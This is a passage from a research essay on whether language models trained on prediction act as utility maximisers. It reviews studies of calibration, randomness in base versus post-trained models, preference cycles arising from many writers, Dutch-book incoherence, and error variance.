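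In the 70/30 case, the single best action is to report 0.7, and a predictor that maximises its expected score always does so. Mixing reports would lower its expected score, as the averaging argument implies. Tossing a coin to choose between reporting 0.6 and 0.8, for example, would raise its average loss from 0.611 to 0.636. An ideal predictor is therefore a utility maximiser whose actions are reports and whose utility function is the log score. Randomly drawing a word from the report does not affect this score, because training compares the report with the recorded text.

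A reward function can specify the prediction target if it applies to the model's reports. The essay *instrumentality makes agents agenty* says a developer could train a predictor by reinforcement learning, with a reward chosen to imitate the log loss. This would be much less efficient but should eventually produce an equivalent model. The essay still calls it misleading to picture the result as an agent with a goal, because training grades each prediction immediately and the model takes no intermediate steps towards a later success. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* similarly describes the loss as a reward function that covers every output the model produces.

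Irrational behaviour does not conflict with the training objective, as long as the behaviour is in the data. Suppose a text records a diner's choices between pairs of dishes, and nine times out of ten the diner takes soup over fish, fish over salad, and salad over soup. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.9 to the usual choice from each pair, for an average loss of 0.325. Choices drawn from these predictions mostly follow the diner's cycle, and no utility function over dishes fits them. A model that removed the cycle by giving 0.9 to soup over salad would have an average loss of 2.083 on that pair. The model maximises its expected score by predicting the diner's inconsistency accurately, even though the choices drawn from its predictions need not maximise anything.

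Bowling and colleagues discuss a related worry, that people are too irrational for a reward to capture what they want. They reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of whoever pursues it. An amateur chess player's goal is easy to express as a reward for winning, but a program trained on this reward would learn not to leave its queen undefended, as the amateur might. Prediction does not separate the goal from the behaviour, because its target is the amateur's play.

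### Objectives that single out a random policy

The case against rewards assumes that a policy's score is the average of some function of outcomes, and that the agent can see what it has already done. Some training objectives do not meet these conditions.

Suppose a program must draw two words without either draw taking account of the other. It earns a point for each word that matches the recorded one and loses a point if its two words are the same. In the 70/30 case, a program that says "soup" with probability q has an expected reward of

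2(0.3 + 0.4q) − (q² + (1 − q)²) = −0.4 + 2.8q − 2q²,

which is highest at exactly q = 0.7. This is a reward that depends on history, since the last point depends on both draws, and it makes the true probabilities the only optimum. But it works for the same reason that the absent-minded driver should randomise, which is that one rule applies at two points the agent cannot tell apart. A program that could see its first word would say "soup" once and "fish" once. That earns 1 on average, compared with 0.58 for the best blind policy, and involves no randomness.

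Forecasters use scores of this type. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the continuous ranked probability score, the most popular one in meteorology for numerical quantities. A forecast scores better when draws from it are close to the actual value, with an allowance for how far apart the draws are.

Another method works even when the program sees everything. Developers can add an *entropy bonus*, which is larger the more evenly a policy spreads its probability:

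Σ π(a) · R(a) − τ · Σ π(a) · ln π(a).

Here τ sets the weight of the bonus. The best policy is unique and gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to the power R(a)/τ. If the rewards for soup, fish and salad are ln 0.5, ln 0.3 and ln 0.2, and τ is 1, the best policy orders them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and scores 0. Always ordering soup scores −0.69. At a τ of 0.5, the best policy orders soup 66% of the time and salad 11%, which are the same figures that sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces. (When developers train language models with rewards, they often use a close relative of this bonus, a penalty for moving away from the base model.)

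The entropy bonus is not a utility function over outcomes. Two programs that both order soup in identical circumstances produce the same outcome, but they receive different bonuses if only one was certain to order soup.

Fairness can also be a reason to randomise. A parent with one concert ticket and two children might judge a policy by the expected share of the child who does worse. If the elder child gets the ticket with probability p, the policy's score is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin. Skalse and Abate call this kind of objective MaxMin and prove that Markovian rewards cannot express it, except in trivial cases. A Markovian reward can combine several objectives only by adding them with fixed weights. A parent who did that would give the ticket to the child with the larger weight or, if the weights were equal, would not care who got it.

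A limit on an average has a similar effect. Suppose a delivery van has a fast route that earns £20 and burns three litres of fuel, and a slow route that earns £10 and burns one. The owner wants the highest average earnings with average fuel use of no more than two litres. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, and always taking the slow one earns £10. Choosing by a fair coin toss earns £15 and burns two litres on average, so it is the best policy. Bowling and colleagues show that objectives with such limits can violate the independence axiom. This one does, because the owner prefers the slow route to the fast one but prefers a coin toss between them to the slow route.

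janus's claim therefore holds against utility functions in the strict sense, where the agent maximises the expected value of a function of outcomes. It does not hold against training objectives in general. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list eleven ways of stating a goal, of which eight can express more than Markovian reward can. Log loss has no special ability to specify random behaviour either. It can do so because, like the entropy bonus, it scores the probabilities themselves.

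A prediction target may still be the most practical choice. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives for policies that see only the current state. It finds that none can both express everything the others can and be easily optimised with current methods. To get the 50/30/20 policy with the entropy bonus, a developer has to know those percentages in order to set the rewards, whereas log loss requires only a record of what people ordered.

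## Do language models randomise where a maximiser would not?

Log loss is lowest when a model's predicted probabilities match the distribution of the data. Training only brings a real network close to that optimum, so we have to check whether actual models behave randomly and whether a maximiser in the same position would too.

A predictor's report can spread its probability over several outcomes for three reasons. First, the predictor may not know the answer. A person has only one birthday, but a model that has not learned it will divide its probability among many dates. Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although he was born in autumn. Second, writers may differ from one another, as when half of a restaurant's customers always order soup and the other half always order fish. Andreas's small network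 learned such a mixture from its three types of encyclopedia author. Third, the writer may have been trying to be random, for instance when choosing lottery numbers. The sampled text can look random in all three cases, but only in the third is the model imitating someone who randomises.

People are bad at being random, so a model predicting such a character would have to favour some numbers over others. When YouGov asked Britons to think of a number between one and ten, 33% picked seven. *A short note on number preference* (Gauvrit and Delahaye) gives a similar figure of 30% for numbers from 0 to 9. The bias also depends on the question. The journalist Ian Leslie describes a 1976 study in which the share choosing 7 fell from 28% to 17% when the range changed to 6 to 15. Adults asked for a sequence of random numbers from 1 to 10 prefer small ones, according to *Not all numbers are equal* (Towse,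 Loetscher and Brugger, 2014). A perfect predictor of people would therefore give 7 a probability of about 0.3 when the text calls for a single random digit. A test that compares the model with a fair ten-sided die would count this as an error.

### Calibration

Randomness that comes from ignorance is easiest to study through *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she forecasts. She can be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated.

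Kalai and colleagues explain why training on log loss tends to produce calibration. Suppose a model gives the texts it considers likely a higher total probability than they have in the data. Multiplying those texts' probabilities by a number slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the model's log loss. If the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training should remove most of the error.

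The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and compared the probability the model gave to each of the answers A to D with how often that answer was correct. The two generally matched before post-training, but matched much less well afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states more generally that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and that post-training hurts their calibration even when it makes them more accurate.

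When answering multiple-choice questions, base models clearly randomise where a maximiser would not. Answers sampled from a calibrated base model at temperature 1 are right less often than they would be if the model always gave the most likely answer. Suppose only two answers are plausible and the model's confidence in the first falls from 55% to 45%. A maximiser that valued correct answers would switch from always giving the first answer to never giving it, whereas the base model would give it 45% of the time instead of 55%. Indifference between the answers would not explain why the model gives each one about as often as it is likely to be right.

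Post-training does not always damage calibration. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that models stay calibrated if developers post-train them on example answers with log loss. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the rewards used in post-training often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) instead calculates a reward from the model's own confidence, and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

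Poor calibration doesn't show that a model is maximising either. A model that gives a probability of 95% to answers that are right 70% of the time varies its answers less than a calibrated predictor would, but the answer it favours may still be wrong. Some of the variation may also shift to differences between wordings of the same question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on how a question was worded than the base version's did.

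### Random numbers and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of base and post-trained models on tasks that call for randomness. It compares Meta's base model Llama 3.1, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), with four post-trained versions at each size. Tulu-SFT was trained further on example answers, and Tulu-DPO on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Tulu-Full combined both methods with reinforcement learning. Llama-Instruct is Meta's own post-trained version.

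West and Potts first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models spread their answers much more evenly, though 7 was their most common answer too. The post-trained models' χ² scores, which grow as the counts move away from equal shares, were roughly ten or more times those of the base models.

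All five 70B models, including the base model, spread their choices less evenly than their 8B counterparts. This is a surprising failure if the aim is an even spread, but a larger base model may be better at predicting people, who also favour 7.

The next task was to write ten random integers in a row. The models then played two games against a program that could read their probabilities for the next move. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table shows how uneven the sequences were and the model's net score in each game (the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost). A perfectly random player would have a net score of 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek, which had seven hiding places.

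| Model | Sequences, χ² (8B) | Sequences, χ² (70B) | Rock-paper-scissors (8B) | Rock-paper-scissors (70B) | Hide-and-seek (8B) | Hide-and-seek (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | 129.1 | 18.3 | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
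| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The results for sequences partly contradict the other results. At 70B, all three Tulu models chose numbers more evenly than the base model did, but partly because they avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 attempts, yet every post-trained model produced sequences with no repeats more often than any other kind. The base models most often produced three repeats, as did a real random number generator. People also avoid repeats when they try to be random, so in this respect the post-trained models resembled people more than the base models did.

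The base model did best in both games at both sizes. In rock-paper-scissors, its most likely move typically had a probability of about a half, while the 70B Llama-Instruct's was close to 1 in some rounds. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. Tulu-SFT, whose post-training used only examples, came second in three of the four game columns. This fits the theory that training with log loss preserves a model's probabilities, while training with rewards may not.

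These results are good evidence that post-training makes models more predictable, but they do not show base models randomising where a maximiser would not. A maximiser trying to win against an opponent that can predict its moves will randomise, as Ben did with his hidden coin. The base model lost less than the others because its play was closer to a maximiser's, and Llama-Instruct's predictable moves were the worse strategy. When the task is to name a single integer, no answer is better than any other, so a maximiser could spread its answers evenly or give 7 every time.

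### Sampling on request

Newer models show the same contrast between base and post-trained versions. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models for a uniformly random digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities directly. The base version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%. The version post-trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. The base model gave 7 only about 12%, far below the 30% seen in people, so it was not simply predicting how a person would answer. It may have been predicting the output of a computer program, since its training text also contains such output.

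Current post-trained models usually fail to produce numbers that follow a distribution the user specifies. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, by requesting 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions. When every number came from a separate request, ten of the eleven models failed on all 15 distributions. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, and so could take account of those they had already written, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions and the best on 40%.

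*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) used a more lenient test with 100 answers to each of 448 problems. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed on 33% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%. The paper also compared three small base models with their post-trained versions, but its text and tables are inconsistent about which did better.

Asking for randomness can make a model less random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how strongly a model preferred one of two answers. Without instructions about probabilities, the preferred answer was about 665 times as likely as the other. When asked for a 70/30 split, the model made it about 2.5 million times as likely.

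The habit of favouring the likelier answer can persist even when it works against the task. When it doesn't, the habit could look like maximising, because a program that earned a point for every match would also always give the likelier answer. Gu and colleagues told several Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, and to choose each equally often so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. A maximiser trying to protect the servers would have randomised evenly, limiting the attacker to a 75% success rate. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3 Flash favoured some servers so heavily that an attacker who knew its habits would have succeeded 96.6% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure was 99.9%.

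The models seem able to randomise when given a random number but lack their own source of chance. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, the larger Qwen3 models could reliably convert it into a draw from the requested distribution. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) asked six models to choose between two actions with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, the three frontier models nearly always took the likelier action. When the target was half and half and the models were shown their earlier choices, five of the six chose each action about half the time, but they did so by switching actions 80% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

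The same study then gave the models a random number generator. The three frontier models used it for every decision and took the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times out of 960, when exact play would average 166. An AI agent with such a tool can therefore randomise accurately when the task calls for it. A maximiser would choose this kind of randomness too, and it does not depend on the spread of the model's own reports.

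### The choice of temperature

The person running a model also affects how random its answers are, by setting the temperature. At a temperature close to zero, even a perfectly calibrated base model gives the same answer every time. Leslie reports that the consultancy Springboards asked chatbots for a random number between one and ten, a hundred times each. GPT answered 7 on 92 occasions, Claude on 90 and Gemini on all 100. Post-training or a low temperature could explain this. Suppose a perfect predictor of people gives 7 a probability of 0.3 and divides the rest equally among the other nine numbers. It would answer 7 about 62% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 91% of the time at 0.3.

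Most of the experiments above used a temperature of 1. Abaskohi and colleagues chose it because it leaves the model's trained probabilities unchanged. Log loss scores those same probabilities, so 1 is the natural setting for testing what a model has learned from prediction. But a developer who wants consistent behaviour from a base model can lower the temperature.

However, temperature does not account for the whole difference between base and post-trained models. West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8B post-trained models, in some cases to 3, until their next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The integers they produced were still less evenly distributed, apparently because much of the extra probability went to answers that were not valid integers. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and never obtained the requested distribution. Higher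 temperatures help some models. Nemotron 3 Super passed about 5% of Abaskohi and colleagues' text and code problems at a temperature of 0.1 and about 40% at 1.2. But *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* calculates that one five-way split would require a temperature of about 56, when the highest setting available to users was 2.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reading a model's probabilities before the program applies any temperature, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and Gu and colleagues did with the digits. This shows how training has affected the probabilities, but it cannot rule out that the predictor is a maximiser, because a maximiser whose utility was the log score would report the same probabilities.

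## Does learning from many writers make a model's choices inconsistent?

Suppose a model learns from reviews of restaurants A, B and C by three equally common kinds of writer, each with consistent preferences. A-fans rank the restaurants A, B, C from best to worst, B-fans rank them B, C, A, and C-fans rank them C, A, B.

If a new prompt specifies only that a writer is choosing between A and B, the best prediction gives A a probability of 2/3, because A-fans and C-fans would both choose A. Likewise, the model gives a probability of 2/3 to B over C and to C over A. A program that always takes the most likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A money pump could exploit this cycle, although no writer in the data has cyclic preferences. If the program instead samples at a temperature of 1, its answers to three separate prompts, one for each pair, form a cycle one time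 in three.

As with the diner whose own choices were cyclic, the cycle is a correct prediction, and removing it would raise the model's log loss. However, the cycle disappears within a single document. If a review has already chosen A over B, the writer cannot be a B-fan. If it then chooses B over C, the writer must be an A-fan, and the model predicts A over C with certainty. If it chooses C over B, the writer must be a C-fan, and the model predicts C over A. Inferring the writer in this way gives a model an average total log loss of 1.10 on the three choices, compared with 1.91 for a model that treats each choice as a fresh prompt. Andreas's small network learned to make the same kind of inference about its three types of encyclopedia author.

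In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) trace the voting paradox to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it. They argue that a language model resembles an electorate because its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values.

A cycle of this kind can only be so strong. In any consistent ranking, at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true, so their three probabilities add up to at most 2 when averaged over any mixture of consistent writers. The restaurant example reaches this limit, with a probability of 2/3 for each statement. No mixture of consistent writers could explain a model that gave a probability of 0.9 to every step of a cycle.

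### How often choices form cycles

The best-known measurement, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found very few cycles in models' preferences. The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, repeated the questions and pooled the results.

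They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The variances allow for some inconsistency around a single ranking. The fit improved as models grew larger, and the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Coin tosses would produce a cycle 25% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

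Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models scale up. However, finding few cycles in a model's choices does not refute the three-writer argument, because a cycle arises only when writers disagree in a particular pattern. If 90% of writers would rank three outcomes in the same order, a model that predicts them well will rank them that way too.

Pooling the two orders also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will choose x over y in one order and y over x in the other, so the pooled result will look like indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position matters in practice, since models choosing between investment portfolios often gave identical portfolios different weights when only their labels or positions changed.

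Models did much worse on a stricter test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into "ladders" of seven steps, each better than the last, such as from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. Models compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a good generator over another outcome at least as often as it chooses a mediocre generator over that outcome.

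Each model therefore produced 3,000 curves, one for each combination of ladder and statement. Each curve shows how often the model chose each of the seven steps. *Strict monotonicity* is the share of curves that never fall. The table gives the results for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning |
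|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning greatly raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM's. Size helped less reliably, since Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. This does not settle whether scale itself makes choices more coherent, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones.

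The two methods can disagree because a curve can fall without producing a cycle. A cycle requires the curve to fall from above 50% to below it. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a curve that falls from 50% to 48% between two steps, which fails their test. A fall from 98% to 95% would also fail, even though the model still chooses both steps over the other statement almost every time. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are also close together, while two outcomes picked at random from a varied list are usually far apart, and it is easier to be consistent about large differences.

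The ladder test is also strict, because a curve has six places where it can fall and passes only if it falls at none of them. If each step independently went the right way 86% of the time, only about 40% of curves would pass, which is close to GPT-5.4's score without reasoning.

Some of the failures are still real contradictions. When Ajayi and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 two steps of the same ladder, it picked the better one 99% of the time. If it chooses step 5 over step 4, but also chooses step 4 over some statement and that statement over step 5, its choices form a cycle.

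A model can also score high without being coherent, because if it ignores the steps, its curve is flat and never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58% of its curves had a statistically reliable upward trend, and at least 22% must have passed without one.

### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues looked for the mixture of writers that the restaurant example describes, which neither of the two tests above does. They began with the usual assumption that a model has one ranking and that cycles are noise around it. Under this assumption, every item has a score, and each choice compares two scores after adding independent random errors to them. So if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The three kinds of restaurant reviewer break this rule badly, because A beats B and B beats C two times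 in three, but A beats C only one time in three.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items on each of four subjects: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the violations of transitivity were too large for a single noisy ranking to explain. They remained significant when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording in the same order. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

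Next they fitted a mixture, in which the model draws one of up to five consistent rankings at random and then answers from it with some noise. They fitted it to four-fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. Human answers to the car dilemmas also split into several rankings. The most common one, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's answers needed only one ranking, which resembled the most common human one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's needed nearly five.

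This is the most direct support for the many-writers explanation, but some models' answers to the factual questions also took several rankings to fit, although a city has only one population. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like errors about Denver than a disagreement between writers. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across questions could look like a mixture of rankings. A good fit therefore shows that a single noisy ranking is not enough to explain the answers, but it doesn't show that the several rankings belong to different people in the training data.

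Ajayi and colleagues found that their models did worst on subjects where writers disagree. Without reasoning, 38% of curves about personal freedom and 40% of those about religion never fell, compared with 68% for life and species. They suggest that the models reproduce the contradictions in their training text. But the comparison rests on eight ladders out of 100, because removing unsuitable ladders left one for religion, three for personal freedom, and four for life and species.

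This explanation has a deeper problem. If every writer agrees that each step on the ladder is better than the one before, any writer who chooses step 4 over some statement will also choose step 5 over it. The proportion of writers who choose the step over the statement therefore cannot fall from one step to the next, however much they disagree about the statement. A model that predicted these writers perfectly would produce curves that never fall.

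Disagreement among writers can produce a fall only if some writers reverse the order of the steps, or if the wording of a step changes which writers the model predicts. The second is plausible for a subject like religion, where a small change in wording can reveal a lot about the writer. For most ladders, though, a simpler explanation is that the models' predictions are imperfect.

### Bets that lose for certain

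The philosopher Simon Goldstein draws a much stronger conclusion from examples like the three restaurants. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, he argues that predicting the next word guarantees incoherent choices, however large the model becomes.

His main example concerns probabilities. Suppose events A and B cannot both happen, and a model draws on three views of how likely they are. When asked for the probability of an event, the model weights each view's estimate as shown in the table.

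| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent, because its figures for A and B add up to its figure for "A or B". The model's most likely answers do not add up. They are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", because two of the views agree on that last figure and together outweigh the other. Suppose the model trades bets that pay $100 if an event happens, at the prices its answers imply. It buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30, so it pays $40 more than it receives. It never recovers that $40, because it wins $100 and owes $100 if either event happens, and no bet pays out otherwise.

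A person who was unsure between the three views would avoid this inconsistency by giving the weighted averages, which always add up. Goldstein argues that a text predictor instead estimates which answer a writer is likely to give, not how likely the event is. He makes the same argument about preferences, using a mixture of rankings in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6.

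The argument assumes that the model's reports remain uncertain and that its reports on related questions fit together logically. Goldstein thinks training on text tends to produce both. He also assumes that each question arrives in a separate prompt. He accepts that the model can be coherent if it can see its earlier answers, and he distinguishes between the model as an agent and the agent within a single context. The restaurant reviewers illustrate the same distinction.

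Learning from many writers does not guarantee inconsistency, at least in preferences. Goldstein says that a cycle will appear somewhere if the model spreads its probability over enough rankings, but that depends on which rankings they are. Suppose writers rank rooms at 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and each prefers temperatures closer to a personal favourite. Four rankings are possible. Even if they are equally common, three of the four put 20 above 18 and three put 20 above 22, so the model's likeliest answers cannot form a cycle. A model that samples its answers may still choose 20 over 18 on one prompt and 18 over 20 on the next, so a trader could make money from it by offering repeated trades.

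Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested how large the losses are in practice. They gave 15 models 60 days of a share's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in each of four ranges and in combinations of them. This made 14 events, each asked about in a separate prompt. From the answers they calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. In one case a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a bettor could secure a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar.

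The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stake against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and almost 20% against Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. These results support Goldstein's prediction that separate prompts produce incoherent answers, and his concession that a single context can prevent this incoherence.

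The results fit Goldstein's explanation less well, because GPT-OSS-120B gave firm answers that were inconsistent with one another. Even at temperature 1, it gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of the questions. Its probabilities must have been concentrated on one answer, whereas Goldstein's argument requires them to be spread over several. Small changes in the prompt had a larger effect. Telling the model that the user's phone battery was at 70%, or that the user had drunk coffee that morning, made its forecasts significantly less coherent.

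However, GPT-OSS-120B is a post-trained model, and Andrews and Sarkar did not test a base model. Goldstein's mechanism is more likely to operate in a base model, whose probabilities usually remain spread out.

### Base models and budgets

Most of the models in these studies are post-trained, and post-training tends to select one character from the many that a base model can portray, so the results cannot separate the effects of predictive training from those of post-training. Few comparisons include base models, and the two available here have opposite results.

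In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) compared five base versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with their post-trained counterparts. They used gambles from experiments on whether people's preferences form cycles. One choice was between a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. Neighbouring gambles differ only slightly, so someone might choose the larger prize when the odds are close and the better odds when they are not, which can produce a cycle.

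Song and colleagues checked 60,000 choices against two conditions. The first is that the majority choices form no cycle. The second is that some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices, which for five gambles is equivalent to the limit in the restaurant example. They found strong evidence of a violation in only 11 cases, all in post-trained models.

The study shows that a base model can learn from an enormous number of writers without producing noticeable cycles, at least over these gambles. This is not quite evidence that base models have consistent preferences, because a model that tossed a coin for every choice would not clearly violate either condition.

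In the ladder experiment, by contrast, the base version of GLM-4.5 had by far the lowest score. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to post-training, because Ajayi and colleagues read the base model's probabilities directly but counted the other models' answers at a temperature of zero. A fall in probability from 0.62 to 0.61 would count against the base model but might not change any answers from a model at temperature zero. The base model also had a reliable upward trend in 87% of its curves, more than most of the others, so its choices followed the ladders in general, though not at every step.

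Economists can also use budgets to test for a utility function. If Anna buys one basket of food when she could have afforded another, she should not buy the second basket on a day when the first would cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies a version of this condition that covers longer chains of purchases.

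*Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarises several tests of how consistently language models choose. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in choices about risk, time, sharing and food, where 1 is perfect consistency. People scored lower in comparable experiments. The tests were easy in one respect, since they used only two goods per choice and a limited number of budgets. A 2025 study by Wen found that models became much less consistent when the prompt gave them a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. This counts against the idea that a model is inconsistent only because it does not know whom to portray, since naming the character should then have made it more consistent.

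*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such results as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Budget tests also don't examine other forms of consistency. For example, an expected utility maximiser should not revise its estimate of an event's probability because someone has offered a larger prize. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) found that stating the payoffs shifted the beliefs of six post-trained Gemma and Qwen models by much more than sampling noise could explain.

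The same study then trained these models further on example answers. Before this training, the smaller models misapplied the stated utilities in 15% to 50% of cases, even when they reasoned first or had examples in the prompt. Training on worked reasoning cut those errors several-fold, and the largest models afterwards made them in fewer than 2% of cases on familiar kinds of question. Learning from examples can therefore make a model more or less coherent, depending on what the examples contain.

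### Errors that vary between attempts

A model can also be inconsistent by giving different answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this kind. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used an equivalent formula based on log loss.

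Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, is different from inconsistent preferences. A program that follows Anna's cycle of soup, fish and salad the same way every time has inconsistent preferences but no variance. A chess program that searches a random sample of moves may make a different mistake in each game, even though its goal is always to win. Error-incoherence can be measured only where there is a right answer. Because it is a share, a model that is nearly always right can score 1 if its few mistakes are random.

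Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions need more thought, which could explain part of this rise, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

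This need not conflict with the finding that reasoning makes GPT-5.4's choices more coherent, because turning reasoning on is different from a model happening to think for longer than usual. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it further, because variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts while bias stays the same.

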